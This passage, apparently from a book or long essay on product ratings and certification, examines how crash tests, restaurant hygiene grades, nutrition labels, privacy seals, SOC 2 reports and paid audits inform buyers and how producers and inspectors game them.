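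IIHS engineers took seven small SUVs with good ratings on the driver's side and ran the same test on the passenger's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating there. The Buick Encore, Honda CR-V and Mazda CX-5 would have been acceptable, the Nissan Rogue and Subaru Forester marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 poor. In the RAV4, the crash pushed the structure up to 13 inches further into the passenger's space than it had into the driver's, and the door opened, which could let a passenger fall out in a real crash. The difference in the Rogue was 10 inches, and the pillar that held the door hinges tore off.

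After removing the bumper covers, the engineers could see that the RAV4 and the Rogue had different structures on the two sides. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical, but the crash still pushed in the passenger's side substantially more. Their makers had probably used a stronger material, or metal a few millimetres thicker, on the driver's side. Even an engineer looking at the bare structure could not have seen that difference, so a buyer in a showroom could not have seen it either.

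Some of the differences had innocent causes. The parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals may brace the driver's side of any car. The gaps in the Tucson and the CR-V were small enough to be normal variation between tests. The Encore's structure did equally well on both sides, but the dummy's head slid between two airbags.

The engineers also ran the older moderate overlap test on the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4, and both did well enough for a good rating. Carmakers sell many of these models around the world, and in countries where the driver sits on the right, testers run the moderate overlap test on that side. Makers of global models therefore had a reason to protect both front seats in that kind of crash. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and its ratings covered only the driver's side, so makers had no such reason to protect the passenger's side in that test, and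 the RAV4 was weak there.

Carmakers put real effort into the driver-side changes, and later records of driver deaths suggest that the changes worked, so it would be wrong to call them theatre. IIHS had encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models quickly. But a buyer who saw a good rating could easily have assumed it covered both front seats.

IIHS later rated the passenger's side as well. From model year 2019, as the table of award requirements shows, a Top Safety Pick needed at least an acceptable rating on that side. By 2023, IIHS reported that virtually every vehicle it tested got a good rating on both sides. Carmakers closed the gap between the two sides once the passenger's side counted towards the award, but that requirement came seven years after IIHS first tested the driver's side.

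### When nearly every car passes

If every car earns the same rating, it cannot help a buyer choose between them. The shared rating can still be a sign of success if weak cars have improved to match the best ones. But carmakers then gain nothing in the ratings by going further, and people continue to die in crashes that the test does not imitate.

IIHS has dealt with this by looking at the deaths that remain and designing harder tests around them. When it began side tests in 2003, about one model in five got a good rating, and by 2021 almost all did. But side impacts accounted for 23% of deaths among people in passenger vehicles in 2019. IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* (2021) describes a new test in which the barrier weighs 4,200 pounds instead of 3,300 and moves at 37 mph instead of 31, giving it 82% more energy. The front of the new barrier also behaves more like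 that of a real SUV or pickup.

IIHS put 20 small SUVs through the new test. All 20 had earned good ratings in the old one, but only the Mazda CX-5 did in the new one. Nine were rated acceptable, eight marginal and two poor. The new barrier tended to bend around the pillar between the front and rear doors and push the doors in, so a strong pillar was no longer enough. In the Honda HR-V, the pillar began to tear away, and the side of the vehicle crumpled almost to the centre of the driver's seat.

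Unlike the stricter education requirement in Spence's example, the harder side test produced new information, because it distinguished among 20 vehicles that had all had the same rating. IIHS's *Most midsize SUVs perform well in new side test* reports better results for the next group, so several carmakers could meet the standard. IIHS has since made its automatic braking test harder too, and only one of the first 10 small SUVs tested got a good rating (IIHS, 2024).

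Euro NCAP also raises its requirements regularly, so five stars from one year do not mean the same as five stars from another. Its rules for 2026 assess safe driving, crash avoidance, protection in a crash, and what happens afterwards, including how easily rescuers can reach people. They also add computer simulations to the physical crash tests to cover a wider range of body sizes. These variations should make it harder to tune a car to the test. But the broader stars will be harder to check, because the Swedish method compares injuries in collisions that have already happened and does not count those a car avoids.

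NHTSA has moved more slowly. Its last major upgrade applied to 2011 models, and the great majority of cars now get four or five stars. The National Consumers League's *NHTSA Delays Updates to the Five-Star Safety Rating Program* quotes one of the group's directors calling the stars a "participation trophy". Late in 2024, NHTSA decided to add four driver-assistance technologies and a pedestrian protection test from model year 2026, but it later postponed the changes to model year 2027. Carmakers had complained, among other things, that NHTSA had not yet published the pedestrian test procedures, and NHTSA accepted that they might not want to redesign cars for a test they had not seen. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* announced the first pedestrian results in September 2026.

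NHTSA puts a tick next to the stars for each driver-assistance technology that meets its requirements. It relies on carmakers' own statements that their systems pass, although its laboratories also run tests. This part of the government's rating is therefore closer to a self-declared label than the stars are. The carmakers' trade group objected that a pass-or-fail mark does not reward smaller improvements. NHTSA replied that ticks had worked before, with the share of vehicles whose collision warning met its requirements rising from about 6% in 2011 to 92% in 2023. Some of that rise would probably have happened without the ticks, as the technology became cheaper.

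NHTSA wants to delay its updated crash and overall star ratings by two years, according to PRIA's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026), an online summary of an August 2026 proposal. The same proposal would drop a side-airbag test because its results had not matched injuries in real crashes and were hard to reproduce. Buyers lose nothing when a test like that is removed. But until the updated ratings arrive, a carmaker whose cars already have five stars cannot improve their NHTSA rating by making the cars stronger, and will have to look to IIHS for a rating that rewards the work.

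## Food grades and nutrition labels

Health departments in many cities inspect restaurants and publish the result as a grade in the window. These grades are harder to check against outcomes than crash ratings, because doctors seldom learn which meal made a patient ill, whereas the police know which car a crash victim was in. In King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, laboratory tests linked only 21 of 3,280 complaints from diners to a local restaurant between 2011 and 2016 (Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias, 2020, *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design*). Researchers therefore have to compare whole regions with and without grades, and in Los Angeles they have reached opposite conclusions about whether the grades prevented any illness.

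### Los Angeles puts grades in the window

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera film of dirty restaurant kitchens on three consecutive evenings. A month later the county government voted to publish hygiene grades. From January 1998, inspectors gave an A card to restaurants that scored 90 or more out of 100, a B for scores in the 80s and a C for scores in the 70s. Restaurants below 70 got a card showing the score itself. Each city in the county could decide whether to make its restaurants display the card, and most required it within a year.

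In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie studied the change using inspection reports, sales tax records and hospital admissions. Average scores rose from about 75 to about 90 between 1996 and 1998, but the county had also changed its scoring rules twice. After allowing for the new rules, they estimated that compulsory cards raised scores by 4.4 points, or about 5%.

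Customers responded too. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene score did. Once restaurants had to display the cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at those with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. When the review site Yelp began showing hygiene scores in San Francisco, intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to restaurants with higher scores (Dai and Luca, 2018, *Digitizing Disclosure*).

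Hospital records suggested that the cards also made people safer. In 1998, admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles County and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. In their full analysis, Jin and Leslie estimated that the cards reduced these admissions by about 20%. They argued that diners moving to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole drop, so some restaurants must have become cleaner.

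This became one of the best-known results in research on disclosure. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) counts nearly 30 places around the world that adopted restaurant grades after the original study came out. In 61% of the policy debates the paper found, officials or commentators cited the fall in illness as a reason to adopt grades.

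### The outbreak before the grades

Ho and colleagues had accepted the result and were using it to plan a trial in Seattle. They noticed that hospital admissions there varied so much from year to year that even a 20% fall would be hard to detect. To find out why Los Angeles had been different, they extended the hospital data from five years to 26. They also collected records of illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report by law, which are much more numerous than hospital admissions. In the late 1990s, Los Angeles had about 213 hospital admissions a year for salmonella but 1,701 laboratory-confirmed cases.

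The longer records showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history hit the south of the state just before the grades began. The main source appeared to be a single large egg ranch. Cases peaked around 1994, then fell as egg producers introduced testing, vaccination and stricter safety rules. Jin and Leslie's hospital data began in 1995, so it included the fall but not the rise.

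Neighbouring Orange County did not grade restaurants, but its salmonella rate changed in almost the same way. The figures below, from Ho and colleagues, are reported cases per 100,000 people.

| Year | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles begins grading) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

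Ho and colleagues then ran Jin and Leslie's analysis on the other Southern California counties, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. None of them had changed its grading policy at that time, but the analysis found the same "effect" there as in Los Angeles.

They also found a problem in the statistical model. Jin and Leslie had used digestive illnesses unrelated to food, such as ulcers, as a second comparison. Their model assumed that outside Los Angeles these illnesses and food-related ones followed the same trend. In fact, food-related admissions were falling and the others were rising. The effect of grading should be

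(change in food-related illness in Los Angeles − change elsewhere) − (change in other digestive illness in Los Angeles − change elsewhere).

With the rest of Southern California as "elsewhere", and changes measured in logarithms, the actual figures give

(−0.19 + 0.19) − (0.08 − 0.09) ≈ 0.

The original model replaces both of the changes elsewhere with a single average of −0.05, and so gives

(−0.20 + 0.05) − (0.09 + 0.05) ≈ −0.29,

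which would be a fall in illness of about a quarter. Almost all of that fall comes from the averaging.

### The reply and the rejoinder

Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply*, finding that food-related hospital admissions in Los Angeles still fell sharply compared with central and northern California. They agreed that Los Angeles did not differ significantly from the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the grades might have had benefits beyond the county. For instance, a restaurant chain could have applied stricter cleaning rules in all its branches in the region.

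Handan-Nader and Ho's rejoinder, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (2019), lists what the two sides now agree on. Jin and Leslie accept that a model is more trustworthy if it lets the two kinds of illness follow different trends. Such a model cuts their estimate roughly in half, even when the comparison is all of California. Both sides also accept that news coverage, political pressure and training for restaurant staff make it hard to isolate the effect of the cards.

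Handan-Nader and Ho give several reasons to doubt the spillovers. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and San Diego is about 120 miles from Los Angeles. Inspectors needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants, so any benefit should have appeared first in Los Angeles and spread gradually. Instead, illness fell across the whole region at the same time, and it had been falling since 1994. Adding just two earlier years of data also showed that illness in northern California had followed a different trend before the grades began, which makes it a poor comparison.

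The outbreak is a much better explanation than spillovers for a decline that began four years before the grades. But the grades may still have had a modest benefit that the corrected analysis could not detect, because its estimate for compulsory cards is zero with a margin of about 20% either way. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, and nobody in this dispute has overturned them.

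The Seattle trial offers better evidence on illness because King County introduced its ratings in random order across four groups of areas during 2017. Handan-Nader and colleagues designed the trial to have an 85% chance of detecting a 20% fall in illness, and they found no significant change. The most favourable result consistent with their data is a 7% fall in reported illnesses. They value a fall of that size at about $220,000 a year, while the county's food safety programme had a budget of $11 million.

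Firestone and Hedberg (2018), in *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA*, found that after New York City introduced letter grades in 2010, salmonella infections fell 5.3% a year faster there than in the rest of the state. But infections fell almost as fast in the surrounding counties, outside the programme. Firestone and Hedberg suggest that commuters benefited from cleaner restaurants in the city, which is more plausible than the same argument for San Diego. The city had also changed its fines, training and inspection schedule, so they could not tell which measure helped most.

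### How an 89 becomes a 90

Jin and Leslie found that inspection scores formed a smooth curve before 1998, but once inspectors began issuing cards, a tall spike appeared at exactly 90, the lowest score that earns an A. Some restaurants may have cleaned just enough to reach 90, but Jin and Leslie thought it much more likely that inspectors were overlooking a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short.

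Unlike the private auditors that food companies hire, a health inspector doesn't lose a fee by giving a low grade. But the inspector has to deliver it in person, knowing that the restaurant will lose customers. San Diego's scores cluster at 90 too, and one inspector there said in 1980 that giving a B for an 89 was "a judgment call".

*Mandatory disclosure, letter-grade systems, and corruption* (Makofske, 2020) tests for grade inflation by restaurant inspectors in Los Angeles. Most violations carry a fixed point deduction, but for 11 of them the inspector deducts either 2 or 4 points, depending on how serious the problem is. Suppose a restaurant has already lost 8 points when the inspector finds one of these violations. A 2-point deduction leaves it with 90 and an A, while a 4-point deduction leaves it with 88 and a B. Restaurants in this position were 28–40% more likely to get the smaller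 deduction, even compared with cleaner restaurants. Where the choice affected the letter, inspectors probably improved the grade in 27% of inspections.

The county tried to correct this in 2017 by deducting 3 extra points from restaurants with two or more 4-point violations. A restaurant with two such violations and no others used to score 92 and get an A. Under the new rule it would score 89 and get a B, unless the inspector recorded one of the violations as a 2-point problem, making the score 94. Makofske (2025), in *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?*, estimates that inspectors became 46% more likely to choose the smaller deduction where the new rule put a letter grade at stake. The inspectors most inclined to do this near the cut-off seemed to be stricter than their colleagues in general, so replacing them might make the scores less reliable.

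King County took more precautions. It based each rating on a restaurant's last four inspections and adjusted for how strict inspectors were in different areas. It also sent separate inspectors, whose findings did not affect the ratings, to watch how restaurants handled food. These inspectors saw no clear improvement. The regular inspectors recorded fewer of the serious violations that counted towards the rating, but about as many minor violations, which did not count, as before. The most likely explanation is that the ratings changed what the regular inspectors recorded more than how restaurants handled food.

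### When producers change the recipe

Nutrition labels depend less on an inspector's judgement than food grades do, because a laboratory can measure the sugar or fat in a packet. They can reduce harm by leading shoppers to choose healthier products or producers to change what they sell. A healthier recipe benefits even people who never read labels.

*A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) combined 60 studies of how labels affect what consumers eat and what producers put in their products. Labels cut consumers' energy intake by 6.6% and their fat intake by 10.6%. They also led producers to cut artificial trans fat by 64% and sodium by 9%, with no significant change in calories or saturated fat. The producer figures come from only a handful of studies, but the contrast between trans fat and calories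 makes sense. A baker can often replace one oil with another without customers noticing, whereas removing calories usually changes how food tastes.

Trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease, came mainly from partially hydrogenated oils. US food labels have had to list it since 2006. Vesper, Kuiper and colleagues (2012), in *Levels of Plasma trans-Fatty Acids in Non-Hispanic White Adults in the United States in 2000 and 2009*, found that the amount in people's blood fell by 58% between those two years. Blood levels indicate harm much more directly than recipes do, but labelling was not the only cause of the drop. New York and some other places had also restricted trans fat in restaurants, and news coverage had given it a bad reputation.

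Chile went further in 2016, when it began requiring black warning signs on packaged foods high in sugar, calories, sodium or saturated fat. *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023) studied breakfast cereals using sales records from Walmart's Chilean stores. Demand for cereals with a warning fell by about a quarter relative to cereals without one. The fall was concentrated among products that shoppers had wrongly believed to be healthy. Shoppers already knew that chocolate cereal was sugary, so they learned little from a warning on it.

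Producers also changed many recipes, and Barahona and colleagues estimate that this added to the benefit for consumers. The law restricted advertising to children and sales in schools as well, so the warnings were not the only pressure on producers.

### Just below the line

A warning that appears at a fixed threshold gives producers a reason to move products just below it. Chile's first limit for sugar in solid foods was 22.5 grams per 100 grams. The maker of a cereal with 24 grams could avoid the warning by removing less than 2 grams. A cereal with 40 grams needed a completely different recipe, and cutting sugar from one with 20 grams made no difference to its label. Barahona and colleagues found that products bunched just under the limits. Chile planned for this by tightening the limits in stages, lowering the sugar limit to 10 grams by 2019.

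Cereals bunch at a sugar limit because manufacturers have removed sugar, though the improvement may be small. An inspector who rounds a hygiene score of 89 up to 90 also produces bunching, but leaves the kitchen as dirty as before.

The American trans-fat rule had a weaker threshold, which let producers declare zero if a serving contained less than half a gram. *Prevalence of Partially Hydrogenated Oils in US Packaged Foods, 2012* (Clapp, Curtis and colleagues, 2014) found partially hydrogenated oils in 9% of leading packaged foods, and 84% of those products declared zero trans fat. Someone who ate several servings a day could consume a meaningful amount of trans fat without seeing it on a label. In 2015, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided to remove the oils from the food supply.

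Producers may also replace an ingredient the label covers with one it does not. In Chile, the share of products containing non-sugar sweeteners rose from about 38% to 44% after the law took effect, according to *Changes in the Use of Non-Nutritive Sweeteners in the Chilean Food and Beverage Supply* (Zancheta Ricardo et al., 2021). Whether this leaves people better off depends on the long-term effects of sweeteners, which researchers still dispute.

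Substitution does not always cancel the gain. In *Food Reformulations to Reduce Trans Fatty Acids*, Mozaffarian, Jacobson and Greenstein (2010) checked 83 reformulated American products and found that in most of them, saturated fat had fallen, stayed the same or risen by less than half a gram per serving. Many people had feared that companies would replace trans fat with saturated fat, but saturated fat was already on the label, so a company that switched to it would have had to show the increase.

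### Labels that sellers can leave off

Since 2014, companies in Australia have been able to choose whether to display a Health Star Rating, which runs from half a star to five stars. Shahid, Neal and Jones (2020), in *Uptake of Australia's Health Star Rating System 2014–2019*, found it on about 41% of eligible products. Around three quarters of the products that displayed it had at least three stars. Many companies with low ratings don't display them, contrary to the theory of disclosure, evidently because they lose too little by leaving them off.

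Companies could also choose how to present a product. Nestlé put 4.5 stars on its chocolate powder Milo, assuming people would mix it with skimmed milk. The powder alone would have earned 1.5. Nestlé removed the stars in 2018 after complaints from health groups. Australian and New Zealand ministers set a target for 70% of eligible products to carry star ratings by November 2025, and in 2024 they asked the food standards agency to prepare for a compulsory scheme in case companies missed it.

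The American food industry's Smart Choices mark had a more basic weakness, because large food companies helped write its rules and paid to use it. In 2009 the mark appeared on Froot Loops, a children's cereal that was 41% sugar by weight and had 12 grams of sugar per serving, the most the programme allowed. The programme suspended itself about two months after its launch, once the FDA had announced that it would look into misleading front-of-packet labels.

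In January 2025 the FDA proposed requiring a box on the front of most packaged foods that rates their saturated fat, sodium and added sugar as low, medium or high. The proposal gave large producers three years to comply after a final rule took effect, so the box could not become mandatory before 2028. Each nutrient would have two thresholds, and a producer whose food was just above either one would have a reason to change the recipe.

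European governments can recommend a front-of-pack scheme but cannot force companies to use it. France, Germany and several other countries recommend Nutri-Score, which grades food from A to E. The European Commission promised in 2020 to propose a single compulsory label by the end of 2022, but missed that deadline amid strong opposition from Italy. In 2024, after a stricter formula lowered the grades of sweetened yoghurt drinks, Danone announced that it would remove Nutri-Score from the ones it sells. Under a compulsory scheme, Danone would have had to show the worse grade or change the recipe.

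## Safety seals that sellers pay for

Sellers paid for the Smart Choices mark, and they also pay for many privacy seals, security reports and food-safety audits. They usually choose the certifier too. Two American food suppliers received top marks from private auditors shortly before deadly outbreaks linked to their food. But paid auditing can work. When a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat changed who chose and paid pollution auditors, both false reports and pollution fell.

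### What a certifier gains and loses

A certifier that refuses a seller loses the fee, and the seller may go to a more lenient rival. A reputation for strictness may also put off other applicants. But a certifier whose seal keeps appearing on bad products may lose the public's trust, and then sellers have no reason to pay for the seal.

Klein and Leffler's point about sellers also applies to certifiers, whose reputations restrain them only if customers are likely to find out about bad approvals. Suppose a certifier charges $5,000 a year and a scandal would cost it $3 million. If approving a doubtful seller carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a scandal, the expected loss is $3,000, so the certifier is better off taking the fee. At 1 in 100, the expected loss is $30,000, so it is better off refusing. The certifier also has an incentive not to look closely, since a thorough examination costs more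 and turns up more reasons to refuse.

A seal that is easy to get tends to attract the sellers who gain most from it. For example, an honest, well-known online shop might gain $4,000 a year from a seal, because its customers mostly trust it already, while an obscure site that secretly sells its visitors' addresses might gain $20,000. At a fee of $5,000, only the obscure site buys the seal. Cutting the fee to $2,500 would bring in the honest shop as well, and raising it to $10,000 would still leave the obscure site as the only buyer.

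Now suppose the certifier makes every applicant stop selling addresses, which earns the obscure site $30,000 a year. That site would now refuse the seal even if it were free, while the honest shop would still pay $2,500. Checking behaviour, unlike raising the fee, therefore meets Spence's condition that a signal must cost bad sellers more. When the certifier only charged a fee, the obscure site was the keener buyer, an outcome economists call adverse selection. Health insurers face the same problem when the people who expect to fall ill are the keenest to buy cover.

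### Which websites carried the TRUSTe seal

TRUSTe began in the late 1990s as a non-profit. According to Edelman, the reputable companies behind it preferred private certification to the privacy rules the FTC was threatening to make. At first a site needed only to have a privacy policy, whatever it said. TRUSTe later added requirements, but one of them, a way to unsubscribe from emails, was already required by federal law. TRUSTe set no limit on how much email a site could send or what software it could offer. It charged up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on sites' own accounts of what they did. Its terms and conditions forbade visitors to rely on its certifications.

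Edelman tested the seal on about half a million of the most visited websites, using traffic data from a large American internet provider. He took data on the sites' behavior from SiteAdvisor, a company that used robots to test websites. The robots entered a different email address in each web form and counted the messages each address received. They also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on separate virtual computers, and scanned for spyware.

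| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

About 0.38% of the untrustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.17% of the trustworthy ones, so a rational visitor who saw the seal should have become slightly more suspicious of the site. Most sites with the seal were still harmless.

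The difference remained after Edelman accounted for a site's popularity and whether its address ended in .com or .org. He also considered whether TRUSTe's members did badly only because they ran complicated sites, which can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways than simple ones. Among sites that offered downloads or email sign-up forms, those with the seal were still less trustworthy.

BBBOnLine, a programme of the Better Business Bureaus, did better, although it also charged certified sites up to $7,000 a year. Three of its members were untrustworthy, compared with the roughly seven expected if they had failed at the same rate as other sites. The programme checked applicants against about three dozen privacy rules and required them to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints.

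A difference of four sites could easily be chance. Among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, BBBOnLine's members appeared to do worse than other sites, though that could be chance too. The data are therefore good evidence that sites with TRUSTe's seal were less trustworthy than sites without it, but weak evidence that BBBOnLine's seal marked more trustworthy sites.

BBBOnLine's strictness also lost it business. By the time Edelman wrote, it had issued only 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed the programme to newcomers. TRUSTe had 1,554 members in January 2006. The bureaus also ran a separate reliability seal with about 50,000 members. They examined these members less closely, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy than those with the privacy seal.

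TRUSTe's membership seems to have got worse as it grew. None of its 28 members in January 1998 failed SiteAdvisor's tests, while 3.4% of its members in January 2006 did. Edelman had only one set of test results, so he had to assume that sites that failed had always behaved badly. But the pattern fits his account of a seal that depends on the reputation of its early members.

### TRUSTe's defence and the FTC's case

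TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study. It said its process was rigorous because about 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal, and every site that earned it first had to change something about its policies, practices or pages. It also objected to the use of SiteAdvisor, which it did not consider an authority on privacy. TRUSTe said that it would "err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy" and that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred the other way.

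Edelman disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, so he had some interest in treating its tests as reliable. But a general bias against certified sites would not easily explain BBBOnLine's result, which came from the same tests. The objection about privacy is stronger. A site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules, so some of the 50 sites that failed may have kept every promise they had made. Edelman answered that visitors don't study the rules and instead take a seal as a general sign of good conduct.

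The study also does not show whether certification improved the sites that applied. A questionable site might have improved some of its practices to get the seal and still been worse than the average site without one. In that case, the seal would have reduced harm a little but misled visitors about which sites were safer.

However, TRUSTe's record on complaints makes large improvements unlikely. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. One source that Edelman cites found only two revoked certificates in ten years. TRUSTe did expel Gratis Internet, which sold the details of 7.2 million people in violation of its own privacy policy, but it had cleared the company in 2004 after users complained.

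TRUSTe and Edelman also argued about four sites that he had named. TRUSTe replied that two of them had left the programme and that it had listed a third by mistake. Edelman pointed out in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that one of the departed sites, Maxmoolah, had been a member for more than 13 months. In a test, an email address given to Maxmoolah received 485 messages a week. The fourth site, Webhancer, made tracking software that Edelman had often seen install itself without consent. TRUSTe said it would make Webhancer submit its software to a new certification programme, but let it keep its existing seal in the meantime.

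TRUSTe told the public that it re-examined every certified company each year. In November 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients keep calling it a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the case and accepted an order that, among other things, banned such misstatements and required it to report in more detail on its certification of children's websites.

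Because TRUSTe settled, no court ruled on the charges. The case was about missing reviews, and the FTC did not need to show that any unreviewed site had harmed anyone. Visitors saw the same seal whether or not TRUSTe had done the review, so skipping it saved work at little risk until a regulator looked at the files.

### Security reports and the accusations against Delve

In the United States, business customers who want a report on a supplier's data protection usually ask for a SOC 2 report, written by an independent accountant. In a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether the protections worked over a period of months.

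Some start-ups sell software that helps suppliers prepare for these audits, and may also refer them to an auditor. An auditor who fails one of these clients risks losing all future referrals from the software company. The Journal of Accountancy warned in February 2026 that auditors' independence could be questioned if they accepted unrealistic deadlines, or if the referring company promised clients favourable results.

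Delve is one of these start-ups. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 to build it, and it soon reached a valuation of $300 million. In March 2026 DeepDelver, an anonymous writer who claims to be a former customer, accused the company of faking compliance (*Delve*, 2026). The main evidence is a leaked set of 494 SOC 2 reports. DeepDelver found the same sentence about scanning devices in 493 of them.

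DeepDelver alleges that the 259 Type II reports in the set had identical test procedures and conclusions. All 259 contained the same sentence, with the same word missing, explaining that the auditor could not test the response to security incidents because none had happened. All 259 also reported no significant changes in people, roles or responsibilities. Some drafts allegedly contained the auditor's conclusions before the customer had described its own company. DeepDelver also accuses Delve of giving customers invented board meeting minutes to adopt as their own.

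DeepDelver is not a neutral witness, since by the post's own account the writer's company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate and kept quiet after Delve's software gave a prospective buyer false answers. According to the post, quite a few large companies ticked a box without opening the report. Others asked for proof, such as the results of a test break-in that had never taken place, and DeepDelver's company lost several deals while it tried to catch up. If that account is accurate, the careful buyers did some of the checking that the report was supposed to do for them.

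Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies the main accusations. Delve says that it only gathers evidence and provides a draft, and that licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. It says overlapping language is normal because its customers adopt a standard set of controls, and that the minutes and policies were templates for customers to correct.

This defence is reasonable for much of the shared wording, since hundreds of small software companies may well protect their laptops the same way. It does not as easily explain why 259 of them would produce identical test results. But Delve's chief executive had told customers that the leaked files were drafts, and one cannot tell from a draft whether an auditor later did the tests and rewrote the conclusions.

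Kaushik later apologised to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, and conceded that the company had grown quickly and that it "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve removed some audit firms from its network, offered its customers free new audits, and stopped using automation that interacted with auditors' work. Kaushik also blamed the leak on an attacker who had bought the product under false pretences, and called some of the claims fabricated. How someone got the files has no bearing on whether the auditors did their tests.

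The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that the start-up investor Y Combinator had quietly dropped Delve. That was a business decision, not a finding of fraud, and Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, stressed that the allegations were unproven.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, has responded to the wider problem without naming Delve. Accounting firms in the United States review each other's work, and in May 2026 the AICPA told these reviewers what to look for in SOC 2 audits. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), audits with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests do not meet professional standards. This still allows standard wording, but not tests that ignore the differences between clients.

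The AICPA also warned reviewers that looking at a single audit is often not enough. When reviewers see signs of risk, such as an implausibly quick audit, they may compare several reports, often about five. A customer who receives one report cannot do this. Each of the leaked reports might have looked normal by itself, and the repetition became obvious only when somebody compared hundreds of them.

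Even an honest SOC 2 report covers less than many buyers assume. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) quotes the security specialist Jeff Brown, who points out that a Type II report was never meant to guarantee security. It covers particular controls during a limited period, so it would not record a leak the following month. Nobody routinely checks whether companies with clean reports have fewer leaks afterwards.

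### Food plants that passed

Food manufacturers and supermarkets often require their suppliers to pass a private safety audit, which the supplier usually arranges and pays for. In 2008 the auditing company AIB International gave a "superior" rating to a Peanut Corporation of America plant in Blakely, Georgia. Over the following months, salmonella in the Peanut Corporation's products made more than 700 people ill, and nine of them died.

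The company knew when the auditor was coming. The auditor was an expert on fresh produce and did not know that salmonella could easily contaminate peanuts. When government inspectors examined the plant in January 2009, they found mould and cockroaches. The company had also shipped products after its own tests found salmonella, which even a careful auditor might have missed on a short visit. A jury convicted the company's owner, Stewart Parnell, in 2014, and a judge later sentenced him to 28 years in prison.

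Kellogg accepted audits that the peanut company had paid for, and lost about $70 million when it had to recall its products. Nestlé sent its own inspectors to the company's plants in 2002 and 2006, and rejected the company as a supplier both times. Nestlé would have had to pay for any recall, so its inspectors had good reason to look for problems.

In July 2011 an auditor gave 96 points out of 100 to the packing house at Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado. The auditor worked for a subcontractor of PrimusLabs, the firm the farm had hired. He noted on the front page of his report that the water used to wash the melons contained no disinfectant, but still rated the farm "superior". The melons carried listeria. The first known victims fell ill within a week of the audit, and the outbreak killed 33 people.

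Investigators for a committee of the US House of Representatives later criticised the auditors for judging the farm by common industry practice rather than the FDA's stricter guidance. The score may therefore have been an accurate result on a poor test. An auditor with no financial tie to the farm might have given it the same 96 using the same checklist.

Two disasters are not enough to estimate how often private audits fail, because many suppliers pass every year without poisoning anyone, and nobody investigates their audits. To find out how often auditors are wrong, somebody has to repeat the measurements at plants that have not caused a scandal, as researchers did in Gujarat.

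### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose its auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it, and the auditor sent the results to the state's pollution regulator. Some factories paid less than proper measurements would have cost, which suggests they were not paying the auditor to take them.

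In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system among 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the factories and put them under new rules for two years.

| | Usual rules | Rules in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | Random assignment |
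| Who paid | The factory, at a negotiated fee | A common pool, at a fixed fee |
| Whether anyone measured again | Rarely | Engineers re-checked a random sample of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | A bonus in the second year |

The researchers also sent engineers to measure pollution at factories under the usual rules, to check the auditors' figures. Auditors reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particles from factory chimneys, a common pollutant, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors' readings bunched just below the limit, much as restaurant scores in Los Angeles bunched at 90.

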